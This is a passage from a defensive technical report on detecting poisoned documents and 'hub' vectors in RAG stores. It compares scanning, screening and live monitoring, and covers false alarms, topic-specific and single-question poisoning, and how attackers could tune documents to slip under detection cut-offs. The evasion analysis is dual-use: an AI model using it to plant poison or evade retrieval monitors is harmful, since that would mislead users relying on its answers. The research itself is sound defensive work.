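Few researchers have tested this approach, and none of the tests here used traffic from a working system. Thornton suggests watching for a document that suddenly starts being retrieved after a long quiet period, but did not test this because it requires data from a system running over time. He did test the score that compares sensitive queries with harmless ones, which is designed for narrowly targeted poison. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it detected 16.7% of the planted documents in the security forum and 66.7% in Wikipedia.

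Thornton also gives 6.8 and 9.7 alerts a day for these two collections. These figures are 0.01% of the collections' 67,941 and 96,561 documents, so they are what an operator would get from scoring every document once a day, rather than counts from a log of real use.

In their later paper, Pathak and Sharma built a live monitor for coordinated groups and tested it on simulated demand. The monitor needs recent queries and each document's arrival date, and it periodically checks recent results. This adds no delay when a document enters the store. However, an attacker who can use the assistant can influence what the monitor measures by sending queries.

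### Exposure, cost and privacy

The three methods differ mainly in how many answers a hub reaches before it is detected. Suppose a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, and a planted page is retrieved for 20% of them. With a monthly scan, the page would reach about 3,000 answers on average, because a page added at a random time waits an average of half a month for the next scan. With a nightly scan, it would reach about 100. A live monitor that raises an alarm once a page has been retrieved for five different questions would need about 25 queries, and a screen that catches the page would keep it out of every answer.

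| | Periodic scan | Screening on arrival | Live counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers affected in the example | 3,000 (monthly) or 100 (nightly) | 0 | About 5 |
| Documents it checks | The whole index | New documents | Documents that users' searches return |
| Queries it uses | Test queries | Sentinels | Real questions |
| Main computing cost | Thousands of searches per scan | A comparison with every sentinel per document | Recording results that already exist |

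A page that fewer queries retrieve takes longer to find in live traffic. At a hit rate of 0.19%, the earlier estimate for an average GASLITE passage, the page would appear about twice a day, so five hits would take nearly three days.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) distinguishes the time a document spends unvetted from the time users are exposed to poison. A poisoned document that passes screening is no longer unvetted, but users can still be exposed to it for years.

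Screening also misses changes made after a document enters the index. A page may pass because good answers outrank it, then be retrieved for more questions when someone deletes those answers. An attacker might also edit a page that has already passed. Pathak and Sharma assume that attackers cannot alter stored vectors, while Habler and colleagues allow for attackers who modify existing items. The database itself is unlikely to detect tampering. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) reports that none of the vector databases it surveyed inspects the contents of stored vectors or keeps a tamper-evident record of later changes. An operator who relies on screening should therefore screen each edited document as if it were new and still scan the index from time to time. Pathak and Sharma's design keeps a periodic scan as a backstop.

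Screening can stop a hub before anyone sees it, which is a stronger reason to prefer it than the one they give, that repeated scans take a lot of computation. Approximate search makes a scan fast. On MS MARCO, the searches in Li, Zhou and colleagues' scan took about seven hours when each query was compared with every document, but six seconds with HNSW, a widely used approximate index. Cisco's scanner does more work per document, but a nightly scan should be practical for most stores.

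Live counts raise a privacy problem that the other methods can avoid by using public or artificial questions. Questions to a company's assistant may reveal an illness or a planned dismissal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an attacker can often recover the approximate content of a text from its embedding, so storing embeddings instead of the questions gives only limited protection. A safer design would assign each query to a topic, add one to each retrieved document's count for that topic, and then discard the query. This is enough to calculate hit rate and spread, but reviewers could no longer see which questions had returned a suspicious page.

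### What to do after an alarm

Quarantine is the easiest response for a new document, since nobody depends on it yet. But quarantine delays publication, which matters for an urgent safety notice. If a document is already in the index, the operator can hide it from searches during review. Keeping a copy helps reviewers trace the source and look for other uploads from the same account.

A reviewer needs to see the questions that returned the document as well as its text. A page about parking that appears for questions about parental leave and invoices is suspicious even if every sentence in it is true. Habler and colleagues plan to add a detector for hidden instructions, which would automate part of the reading. But an attacker who writes the vector directly can attach ordinary text to it. The reviewer can test for this by embedding the text again and comparing the result with the stored vector.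 A large difference means the vector did not come from that text or someone used a different model.

Permanent removal is appropriate for documents confirmed as poisoned, but if the attacker altered a legitimate page, the operator can restore the last clean version instead. Automatic removal is riskier. After Li, Zhou and colleagues deleted every document above their cut-off, search recall was between 94 and 96%, probably because the rule also removed some useful documents. Rebuilding the index does not remove a hub, because its vector is added back with the others.

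The operator can also keep a document but subtract a penalty from its similarity scores. Habler and colleagues expect this to make a hub less visible with little effect on other results, but they report no test of it. In the ImageBind experiment, the planted pictures had an average similarity of 0.392 with the captions, against 0.311 for the correct pictures. A penalty of 0.1 would put a typical hub below the correct picture, but the hub might stay in the top ten because most unrelated pictures scored near zero. Down-ranking therefore suits a legitimate page that appears too often, but it is a poor response to a hidden instruction, which may need only one retrieval to do harm.

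Adjusting every document's similarities to suppress hubs, without first identifying any, harms search more. The best of the three methods that Li, Zhou and colleagues tried cut the planted vectors' share of the top ten results to between 2 and 12%, but left search recall at only 59 to 77%.

### How far the tests can be trusted

The perfect scores come from tests on few hubs. At 95% confidence, finding 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%, and finding 24 out of 24 with one as low as 88%. Even these limits assume that the hubs are independent examples of what attackers might do, but each set was made with a single method.

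Most of the attackers also made no effort to avoid detection. Habler and colleagues built their hubs without using knowledge of the scanner, and list attackers who adapt to it as future work. Pathak and Sharma allowed the attacker to know about the screen, but their later paper describes the attacks in the earlier one as non-adaptive. An attacker who knew the cut-off could reduce a document's reach until it passed. With a cut-off of 0.07%, such a document would appear for at most about one sentinel query in 1,400, so the screen would still force the attacker to use at least 286 documents, rather than a single universal hub, to cover 20% of the queries.

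The only outside test of Cisco's scanner found for this report is by Pathak and Sharma, who ran it on their own store of 100,000 documents. The scanner found all 24 of their universal hubs at a review budget of 0.4%, or about 400 documents. They used their own hubs and sentinels, so this was a test in a new setting rather than a replication of Cisco's experiment. No outside test of Pathak and Sharma's own screen was found.

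Neither team has published results from a working system with known attacks. Recall is still unmeasured in live knowledge bases, where documents and questions change every day.

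## False alarms from legitimate documents that are retrieved widely

Poisoned documents are rare, so most of the documents that a breadth monitor flags will be legitimate. These false alarms take up reviewers' time and can also hide an attack. Habler and colleagues ran their scanner on a collection with 15 harmless universal hubs and 10 poisoned hubs aimed at particular subjects. The budget allowed ten reviews, and harmless hubs took all ten, so no poisoned hub was reviewed even though the poisoned hubs ranked high (AUC 0.995).

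### Which legitimate documents set off the alarm

Pathak and Sharma calibrated their screen to hold back about 1% of random documents, froze the cut-off, and then scored several kinds of legitimate document. They repeated the whole procedure on a second store of 100,000 documents, made up of encyclopedia entries and other general web text. The table gives the share of each kind that set off the alarm:

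| Legitimate documents | Finance and medicine | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hubs | 86% | 94% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Random documents | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages | 0% | Not reported |

The main problem is natural hubs, which are legitimate documents that are retrieved widely. Definitions and overviews, such as glossaries, set off the alarm about as rarely as random documents did.

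The 86% false-alarm rate is partly a result of how Pathak and Sharma defined natural hubs, though. They defined them as the 1% of documents retrieved for the most queries. Their cut-off also flags about 1% of documents, so the two groups are nearly the same. If the random sample came from the whole store, its 1.2% rate implies about 1,200 alarms among 100,000 documents, and the 862 flagged natural hubs would make up about 70% of them.

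The figure for overviews also needs careful interpretation. Pathak and Sharma removed natural hubs from that group before testing it, so a glossary that was a hub counted as a natural hub instead. Removing natural hubs from the random documents too would lower their rate to about 0.3%, so overviews may set off the alarm about three times as often as comparable documents. Both rates are based on few alarms (16 overviews and 24 random documents), and about 99% of overviews did not set off the alarm. Nobody has reported what the natural hubs contain, so it is unclear how many are useful pages.

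In a study of image search, *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often each picture appeared in the top 15 results for a set of captions, and how often it suited the caption. Pictures with extremely high counts were mostly poor matches, and most suitable matches came from pictures with lower counts. If text behaves the same way, a very high hit rate usually reflects a flaw in the embeddings rather than a page that everyone needs.

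### Hubs made by the embedding model

Natural hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where a document is more similar to the others than they typically are to one another. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured a gap related to this difference for three common text models (BGE, Contriever and GTE) and found it stayed clearly above zero with cosine similarity.

Skewness also depends on pooling, the way a model combines the vectors of a text's tokens into one embedding. In the *HypRAG* test, the highest and lowest skewness figures, 141 and 17, came from two versions of one model that pooled differently. Switching models can therefore create a new set of natural hubs even if the documents don't change.

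Operators can reduce natural hubs by adjusting the embeddings or the similarities. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, combined two such adjustments. On one model, this cut hubness by about 75% and a text classifier's error rate by about 9%. Operators should test any adjustment on real searches first, since Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the ones they tried sharply lowered search recall.

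### Pages that many people need

Chang and colleagues note that some documents are relevant to more queries than others because of their length, citation counts and other factors. A detector that flags widely retrieved documents could therefore raise a false alarm on a company's staff handbook or policy index. Apart from the test on overviews, no published figures show how often this happens.

A news event or product launch can also raise a page's query demand, meaning the number of different questions it is relevant to. Suppose the company introduces a new expenses system. For a week, staff ask about logins, receipts, approvals and missing payments, and the same launch page is retrieved for all these questions. Counting each distinct question once does not prevent this false alarm, because the questions are different.

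Whether this causes an alarm depends on the monitor. Live retrieval counts would rise at once. A scan with fixed test queries would give the launch page the same hit rate as before, because the test queries don't change with what staff ask. That scan might raise a false alarm months later, when someone refreshes the test queries from a log full of launch questions. Chang and colleagues say that query logs over-represent certain topics, but they expect a large enough set of queries to dilute this bias. No study found for this report measured false alarms after a real event.

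Checking how many subjects a document is retrieved for can help avoid a false alarm on a launch page, since its hits all come from one subject. This check is less useful for a handbook, which may correctly appear for questions on leave, pay, travel and equipment.

### Copies, boilerplate and short passages

If a company keeps a copy of its travel policy in each of three folders, a search that returns one copy will usually return all three. If the policy is popular, the monitor will raise three alarms for one document. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 15 retrieved chunks are often five distinct passages, each returned about three times. A monitor can avoid the extra alarms by grouping identical texts and counting each group once per query.

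Near-identical documents are harder to group. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements that differed mainly in names, dates and a few other details. More than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. Choosing agreements at random would have been wrong about 99.7% of the time, so the search barely distinguished between them. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to each chunk to identify its source greatly reduced these errors across the legal collections they tested.

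This shows that boilerplate confuses retrieval, but not that it creates documents that are retrieved widely. When hundreds of agreements contain nearly the same clause, they compete for the same places in the search results, which should lower each one's hit rate. A standard disclaimer stored only once might behave differently, but there is no direct test of that.

The evidence on short passages is mixed. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that retrievers scored a single relevant sentence higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. The extra text dilutes the match. Thakur and Kamalloo (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, found that retrievers also preferred short passages in a collection of debates, even though many of those passages contained no argument. They removed passages of fewer than 20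 words to clean up the data.

Results in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, a paper from November 2026, suggest instead that long passages are more likely to be hubs. In the paper's tests on online comments, longer texts had embeddings closer to the average direction, with a correlation of 0.60 between log length and closeness for the BGE model.

Both findings can be true, because a short passage may match one question very well without lying near the centre of all questions. None of these studies counted how many unrelated queries retrieved each passage. Pathak and Sharma dropped passages under 80 characters, so their false-alarm rates do not settle the matter either. An operator can check by comparing hit rates for short, medium and long passages in the store.

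### Small and sparse stores

In a store of 200 pages that returns ten results per query, the average page appears for 5% of queries. That is about 70 times the cut-off Pathak and Sharma used for 100,000 documents, so an operator who copied their cut-off would flag nearly every page.

Gaps in coverage make the problem worse. If a company has only two pages on parental leave, a system that always returns ten results must fill the remaining eight places with other pages. General pages about staff benefits may fill those places repeatedly. Discarding results below a minimum similarity would remove some of these hits.

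In an extreme example from a *HypRAG* case study on a television manual, one embedding model returned generic passages on picture quality, a smart-home app and antenna connections for every query, including one about a guide to the voice assistant. This is weak evidence because the paper promotes a rival model and describes only one query in detail.

Pathak and Sharma saw a related effect in a collection of COVID-19 papers, tested with only 50 queries. Legitimate documents there were so concentrated that scoring documents within their topic worked worse than scoring them across the whole store. Elsewhere, scoring by topic wrongly flagged 33% of definitions and overviews with one of five embedding models, and none with the other four.

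### Can the hit rate separate natural hubs from planted ones?

Pathak and Sharma say that it cannot, because both kinds of document behave like hubs. Their own results support this only for weaker attacks.

The median natural hub was retrieved for 0.11% of the sentinels, or about six queries, and 99% of natural hubs were retrieved for no more than 0.29%, or about 16. In one attack, the planted hubs targeted a single topic and partly avoided other queries, but they were still retrieved for an average of 6.6% of all sentinels, or about 368 queries. This is 23 times the 99th percentile for natural hubs. A cut-off far above 0.07% would therefore flag a typical planted hub of this kind while flagging very few natural ones.

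The drawback is that a higher cut-off gives attackers more room. The last column below shows the minimum number of documents an attacker would need to cover 20% of queries if each document stayed at the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Natural hubs flagged, out of 1,000 | Documents the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 862 | 286 |
| 0.11% | About 500 | 182 |
| 0.29% | About 10 | 69 |

The higher cut-offs would also miss some weaker hubs. At the next level of suppression that Pathak and Sharma report, the planted hubs reached 25% of their target topic and an average of 1.1% of all sentinels. The lowest cut-off missed 7.5% of these hubs even though their average was about 16 times as high, so individual scores must vary widely. The highest cut-off in the table, 0.29%, would therefore miss more of them, although the average is nearly four times that high. The published averages do not show how many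 more.

Planted texts may overlap with natural hubs even more. The average GASLITE passage had an estimated hit rate of 0.19% (see earlier), which is between the median and the 99th percentile for natural hubs. This suggests that a cut-off of 0.29% would miss many realistic planted texts, though the comparison is rough because the store in the GASLITE estimate was 88 times as large.

Two cut-offs would use these differences better than one. The operator could quarantine any document above 0.29% until someone reads it, and for documents between 0.07% and 0.29%, check only the source. Both cut-offs would need calibrating for the operator's own document store.

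#### Comparisons in other collections

The gap between planted and natural hubs can be much larger for images. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageBind experiment, the planted picture ranked first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub, which ranked first for 102. The gap was smallest when OpenCLIP-ViT searched 200 bird pictures using other bird pictures. There, the planted hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural one.

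That gap is narrow partly because it counts only first-place results, since the same planted hub reached the top ten for 91% of queries. Zhang and colleagues do not give the top-ten figure for the strongest natural hub, but the two would probably be easier to tell apart if a monitor counted all ten results.

In Habler and colleagues' audit of a million web passages from MS MARCO, 99.9% scored below about 5. Planted hubs scored 13 to 17, but they were in other, much smaller data sets, so the scores are not directly comparable.

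The audit has two further limits. It treats every passage as clean, although nobody checked whether these web pages included spam written to rank widely. It also used the scanner's usual mix of test queries, made from stored passages, instead of the real questions that come with MS MARCO. Natural hubs might have scored higher with real questions, since real queries concentrated their hits on fewer documents in Sinha and colleagues' study.

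### Attacks that use existing hubs

A hub can be harmful even if it arose naturally. In the 2026 master's thesis *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root studied AI agents that store past conversations and retrieve them later. The attacker cannot insert memories directly and does not know what users will ask. Instead, the attack selects conversations already in the memory that lie close to the memory's natural hubs. These conversations are then retrieved for many unrelated questions and displace more useful memories, which makes the agent's answers worse.

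Such an attack is hard to spot from the text, because each conversation may be genuine. Similarly, someone could add a false bank account number to a shared wiki page that is already a natural hub. The false number would then be retrieved as widely as the page, and a small edit may barely change the page's hit rate. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping a list of natural hubs and requiring approval for any edit to them.

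### How a reviewer can settle an alarm

The source of a document is the quickest thing to check. Pathak and Sharma calculate that a rule rejecting every document from an untrusted source would keep false alarms to 1% only if at least 99% of legitimate documents came from trusted sources. Checking sources is more practical after a document has been flagged for being retrieved widely. Suppose 80% of the legitimate documents in a store of 100,000 come from trusted sources. Rejecting the rest would block 20,000 documents. If the monitor flags 1,200 documents and 80% of those come from trusted sources, a source check clears 960 and leaves 240 to read. Pathak and Sharma recommend combining the two checks but have not tested the combination.

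Trust should depend on who wrote or last edited the text, since an attacker can put a page in a trusted folder. This check fails if the attacker has taken over a trusted account, so documents with very high scores should get a full review whatever their source.

A document's age is weaker evidence. A document that has not changed since before outsiders could upload anything is unlikely to be poisoned, but a recent upload date proves little, because natural hubs also start getting hits on the day they are added. The timing of a rise in hits is more informative. If dozens of old pages become hubs on the day the operator changes the embedding model, the change of model is the likely cause. If one page becomes a hub just after an edit, the reviewer should compare the versions before and after the edit.

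The reviewer can then sample perhaps 20 of the queries that returned the document and count how many the document helps to answer. Zhang and colleagues favour a similar measure for natural hubs, the number of irrelevant queries that retrieve them. In the bird collection, some natural hubs appeared for up to 100 queries, but a picture was relevant to only about 28 queries, so up to about 72 were irrelevant.

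This test separates useful pages from hubs, but not natural hubs from planted ones, since both appear for questions they do not answer. A planted page can also pass by giving relevant but false answers. The reviewer therefore has to consider the source and the content together:

| Source | Does it answer the queries? | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | A useful page | Approve it |
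| Trusted | No | A natural hub or an altered page | Check recent edits, then rewrite or down-rank it |
| Unknown | Yes | A useful page or convincing false information | Check its facts against a trusted source |
| Unknown | No | A natural or planted hub | Keep it out of the results |

Recording which hubs a reviewer has approved as harmless stops them from filling the alert budget at every scan. The record should identify the exact text and embedding model, so that a change to either triggers a new review.

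## Poison aimed at one topic or one question

A planted document can do harm without being retrieved widely. A page of false expenses rules only has to appear for questions about expenses, and a page giving a false bank account number for a supplier only has to appear when someone asks how to pay that supplier. Attackers who want to avoid a breadth monitor also have reason to aim narrowly, because a page's hit rate rises with every extra subject it is retrieved for.

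### Hubs aimed at one topic

Zhang and colleagues made topic-specific hubs for their caption searches and defined a topic in two ways. Some hubs targeted every caption that contained a chosen word. For others, the researchers sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning, with about 25 captions each, and targeted one cluster. The table gives the share of captions whose top ten included the hub:

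| Hub aimed at | Target captions | Other captions |
|---|---|---|
| A word | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| A cluster | 100% | 18.4% |

The cluster hubs' off-topic appearances, which Zhang and colleagues call a modest trade-off, would make these hubs easy to detect, even for a breadth monitor that ignored topics. A share of 18.4% is about 4,600 captions, while the average picture in that collection appears for 50. The word hubs are harder to detect because they appeared for only about 175 unrelated captions, or 3.5 times the average, and some natural hubs probably do the same.

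Attackers also need to know less about users' queries when they target a topic. Zhang and colleagues built hubs from a video collection's captions instead of the real ones. Universal hubs then ranked first for 36% of captions, while cluster hubs ranked first for 91% of their target captions. The comparison somewhat favours the cluster hubs, because the researchers used the real captions to form the clusters.

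In text, too, attacking one topic is much easier than attacking all topics. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, such as Harry Potter, from real web searches and planted ten passages per subject among 8.8 million. On six of the nine models, at least one of the ten reached the top ten results for an average of more than half of the unseen queries on the subject. Against general queries, 100 planted passages had reached the top ten for fewer than 20% of queries on most models. Two newer retrievers, Qwen3 and GTE-ModernBERT, were about as easy to attack by topic as the average older one.

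These passages are much harder to detect than the cluster hubs. Suppose ten passages together are retrieved for half of a topic's queries, with little overlap, and the topic accounts for 0.2% of all queries. Each passage is then retrieved for about 5% of the topic's queries, or about 0.01% of all queries. A set of 1,000 general test queries would retrieve each passage about 0.1 times on average, while 200 test queries on that topic alone would retrieve it about ten times.

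### Query-bank normalisation

Some search systems reduce hubs by lowering the scores of items that match too many queries. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, query-bank normalisation, which compares each item with a stored bank of typical queries. When the best match for a user's query also appears in the results for at least one bank query, the system replaces its similarity s(q, d) with

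exp(β · s(q, d)) / Σ_b exp(β · s(b, d)).

The sum is over the bank queries b most similar to the item, and β controls the strength of the adjustment. An item that resembles many bank queries has a large denominator and therefore a low score.

In an example with a bank of 100 queries and β set to 20, a universal hub that has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to every bank query gets a score of 0.01. A correct picture that has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and to one bank query, and 0 to the other 99, gets 0.83, so it now ranks above the hub.

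A topic-specific hub escapes this penalty. If only one bank query is on its topic, a hub with a similarity of 0.39 to that query and to the user's, and 0 to the rest, scores 0.96 and still beats the correct picture. With 25 bank queries on the topic, its score would fall to 0.04. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for their results, namely that the targeted queries differ from the typical queries in the bank:

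| Hub | First place before | First place after | Top ten before | Top ten after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Aimed at a cluster | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Aimed at a word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |

The percentages for the cluster and word hubs count only their target captions. Search quality did not suffer. With no hub planted, the correct picture ranked first 49.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% before.

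Even for universal hubs, the fall to 0% overstates the protection in a RAG system, because the hub still reached the top ten for one caption in eight. With a faster version of the method, the hub reached the top ten for 45% of captions. The slower version has to recalculate its figures whenever someone adds an item. Otherwise, a new hub goes unpenalised until the next update.

Normalisation can also make a topic-specific hub harder to find. It reduced how often the cluster hubs appeared for other captions from 18.4% to 7.6%, but barely changed how often they appeared for the target topic. An operator who uses normalisation should therefore count hits both before and after applying it.

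### Should each topic have its own score?

An obvious remedy is to measure hit rates within each topic. The two teams that tested this reached opposite conclusions.

Habler and colleagues found it essential to scan with queries from one topic at a time. In the test described earlier, 15 harmless universal hubs kept all ten poisoned topic-specific hubs off the review list. When the researchers ran only queries from the target topic, the scan found all ten.

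Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit. Within each topic, they calculated the robust z-score described earlier, with its floor on the divisor, and then took the document's highest score across all topics. They compared this with the plain hit rate across all sentinels, on hubs that avoided off-topic queries to varying degrees:

| Penalty on off-topic retrieval | Target-topic queries reached | All sentinels reached | Recall, whole store | Recall, by topic |
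|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | Below 0.05% | 35.5% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 0% | Below 0.05% | 0% | 0% |

Hubs that were retrieved less often for other topics were also retrieved less often for their own. Pathak and Sharma count a hub as effective only if it reaches at least 20% of the questions on its target topic, which excludes the last two rows. This threshold seems to make the defence look better than it is, because a page that reaches 7% of the questions about expenses still misleads people, and an attacker can plant several such pages.

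Over five repetitions, the topic score's largest advantage at any penalty averaged 1.8 percentage points, but it was zero in three of them. On hubs made of actual text, which are harder to catch, recall averaged 85% for the topic score and 91% for the whole-store score, and the whole-store score had higher recall in four of the five runs. The whole-store score's recall still ranged from 79% to 100%, so neither score is dependable against text.

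Detection depended more on the embedding model than on which score was used. At the main test setting, both scores caught every topic-specific hub on four of the five models, but only 58% on the fifth, e5-large.

#### Why the results differ

Pathak and Sharma explain their result by anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone. The average query on any one topic points in much the same direction as the average of all queries. Moving a document's embedding towards one topic therefore also moves it towards the others, so it is hard for the document to stand out within one topic without also standing out in others.

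This fits the table, where hubs that reached 59% of their topic also appeared for hundreds of sentinels. It fits the comparison of models less well. The average cosine between a topic's centre and the overall centre was 0.96 for e5-large but only 0.47 for MiniLM. If crowding were the whole explanation, the topic score should have helped on MiniLM, but it did not. Crowding does not explain the poor recall on e5-large either, because gte-large was almost as crowded, at 0.95, and both scores caught every hub there.

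The cut-off is probably part of the answer. A document's overall hit rate is

h = w·s + (1 − w)·u,

where w is the topic's share of the test queries, s is the document's hit rate within the topic, and u is its hit rate outside it. In Pathak and Sharma's main test, an average topic with queries had about 16 of the 5,571 sentinels, or 0.3%. With a cut-off of 0.07%, a document that reached 24% of such a topic would set off the alarm even if no other query retrieved it. The whole-store cut-off was so low, at about four hits, that it could work as a topic detector too. The topic score was hardly more sensitive. On it, 99% of definitions and overviews scored 3 or less, which in a topic where most documents have no hits means three hits.

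A poisoned page aimed at a narrower topic could pass the whole-store check. If expenses accounted for 0.05% of the test queries, a page retrieved for all of those queries and no others would have a hit rate of 0.05%, low enough to pass.

Habler and colleagues' scan had a different problem, which they call budget saturation. Suppose a topic makes up 2.5% of the queries. A hub retrieved for 90% of those queries and no others has an overall hit rate of 2.25%, far above that of an ordinary document but far below the 30% of a universal hub. If there are 15 universal hubs and the review list has ten places, the universal hubs fill the list and the topic hub is left off. It would rank above them if only queries on the topic were counted, with a hit rate of 90% against their 30%. Documents do not compete for places in Pathak and Sharma's screen, because every document above the cut-off sets off an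 alarm.

Pathak and Sharma suggest instead that scanning by topic helped Habler and colleagues because their topics were isolated from one another. The AUC of 0.995 in the whole-store scan makes this less likely, because it means the topic-specific hubs already ranked near the top. If the collection had about 5,000 items, as in the scanner's other tests, each poisoned hub ranked below about 25 legitimate items on average. Reviewing 40 documents instead of ten would probably have found most of the hubs.

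Scanning one topic also took less review work in this test than it would in practice, because the researchers knew which topic to scan. An operator who didn't know and reviewed ten documents for each of 40 topics would read 400 documents. It makes more sense to remove known harmless hubs from the review list and run separate scans only for a few topics where false answers would be especially harmful, such as payments.

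#### A topic with too few test queries

Both of Pathak and Sharma's scores failed in one isolated subject, the COVID-19 papers mentioned earlier, where an effective hub could get few hits across the whole store. Those papers made up 34% of the documents but had only 50 of the 10,200 queries, about 0.5%. Of those 50 queries, 25 served as sentinels. A hub that reached 20% of the sentinels would get five hits, barely above the cut-off, so a slightly lower count by chance would let it through. More test queries on the subject should help, although Pathak and Sharma leave a controlled test of this to future work. The problem may extend beyond this subject, since the attacks could not target the 172 topics that had no queries.

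### Poison for a single question

Much of the research on poisoning concerns even narrower attacks. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, considers an attacker who picks a question and a false answer to it, for example that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. For the attack to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted text for that question, and the text must lead the language model to the false answer. The text need not be retrieved for any other question. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2.7 million texts, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker had no access to the retriever or the language model.

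Later attacks needed fewer documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticised the assumption that an attacker can plant many texts for each query, and studied attacks that plant only one. *ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, also uses one document per question, written as ordinary factual prose. It succeeded for 61 to 91% of questions across three question sets and four language models, compared with 22 to 46% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one document.

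ToxicRAG's stores were very small, which made the planted passages easy to retrieve. The store for the Natural Questions set held about 120 legitimate passages and 100 planted ones. The success rate was lowest, at 61 to 63%, in the largest of the three stores, which held 9,139 legitimate passages. But narrow poison can also reach the results in a large store. For each of 50 known queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed one passage at that query in a store of 8.8 million passages, and it ranked first every time on all nine models.

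An attacker does not need to know the exact wording of the question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per query in two scientific collections and varied how much of the query the attacker knew. For long queries in one collection, knowing four of the main words (about 40% of them on average) was enough for planted documents to reach the top ten results 89.5% of the time. The search combined keyword matching with a simple form of semantic matching, so hybrid search is not a general remedy for narrow poison.

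#### Why a breadth monitor misses it

The page with the false bank details might be retrieved only when someone asks how to pay one supplier. If none of the 5,571 sentinel queries covers this question, the page gets no hits, like most legitimate pages in a large store. If one does, the page's hit rate is 0.018%, about a quarter of Pathak and Sharma's cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to a single hit would flag every page that answers any sentinel query. Adding rewordings of the question would not help either, because a monitor should count each distinct question only once. Pathak and Sharma place this type of attack outside the scope of their screen.

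ToxicRAG's results show that such documents can look ordinary. In the Natural Questions test, planted documents filled 47% of the places in the five-document result lists. The test used 100 questions and 100 planted documents, so each planted document appeared for an average of 2.35 questions, compared with about 2.3 for all documents in the index, planted or not.

In the test with 9,139 legitimate passages, each planted document was retrieved for an average of only 0.7 questions, but this was about 13 times the average for that index. A monitor could not rely on seeing such a large difference, because all 100 queries in the test were questions under attack. With general test queries, most of these documents would probably not have been retrieved at all.

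When an attacker targets many questions at once, each planted document is retrieved for slightly more queries. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for each of 323 queries in a medical collection, making up 31% of the total. With semantic search alone, planted documents took an average of 7.2 of the top ten places, and many appeared for questions they did not target. Each one still appeared for only about 1.4 of the 323 queries, compared with an average of 0.6 for all documents. A surge of 1,615 uploads would be a much clearer warning than a hit rate 2.4 times the average.

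A single planted document can also escape detectors that compare the retrieved texts with one another. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a detector that looks for an answer recurring across several retrieved documents. The paper states that the detector has not been validated for isolated single-document poisoning.

### Looking for unusually narrow retrieval

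Thornton's query pattern differential (QPD), published in March 2026, looks for documents that are retrieved narrowly rather than widely. It is the score described earlier, f_s / (f_s + f_h), where f_s is the share of sensitive queries that retrieve a document and f_h is the share of harmless queries that do. A sensitive query might ask for a way around a login check.

Thornton measured the score on Wikipedia articles and on a computer security forum:

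| Collection | Best F1 | Recall at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.63 | 67% |
| Security forum | 0.17 | 17% |

F1 combines recall with precision and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detection score did better than the three other methods compared, none of which exceeded an F1 of 0.40 on Wikipedia or 0.014 on the forum. But Thornton's summary of the paper attributes the F1 figures to "optimistic thresholding", so an operator setting the cut-off in advance should expect lower ones.

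The samples were probably very small. Thornton's comparison of the two collections used nine attacks on each, with two planted documents per attack. If the detection test used the same 18 documents in each collection, it would have found 12 of them in the Wikipedia collection, with eight false alarms, and three in the forum collection, with 14 false alarms.

Planted documents are harder to detect on the forum because a large share of its legitimate posts are about getting around security controls, so they too appear mainly for sensitive queries. The same problem would affect many specialist stores. On Wikipedia, few legitimate articles appear for such queries, so few compete with a planted document for a high score.

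#### How the score falls as breadth rises

Suppose an operator runs 20 sensitive and 100 harmless queries, and a planted document appears for all 20 sensitive ones. Its score then depends entirely on how many harmless queries also retrieve it:

| Harmless queries that retrieve it | Overall hit rate | QPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.91 |
| 50 | 58% | 0.67 |
| 92 | 93% | 0.52 |
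| 100 | 100% | 0.50 |

The broadest documents get the lowest scores, so an operator who relied on this score alone could miss a universal hub. Calculating the score from raw counts instead of shares would make this worse. The document in the last row would score 20/120, or 0.17, because the test had more harmless queries than sensitive ones.

Thornton's test on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles produced documents like those in the last two rows. On average, they were retrieved for 92 to 100% of harmless queries, which would put their scores at about 0.50 to 0.52. A breadth monitor should detect them easily if they are retrieved as often across a wider set of queries.

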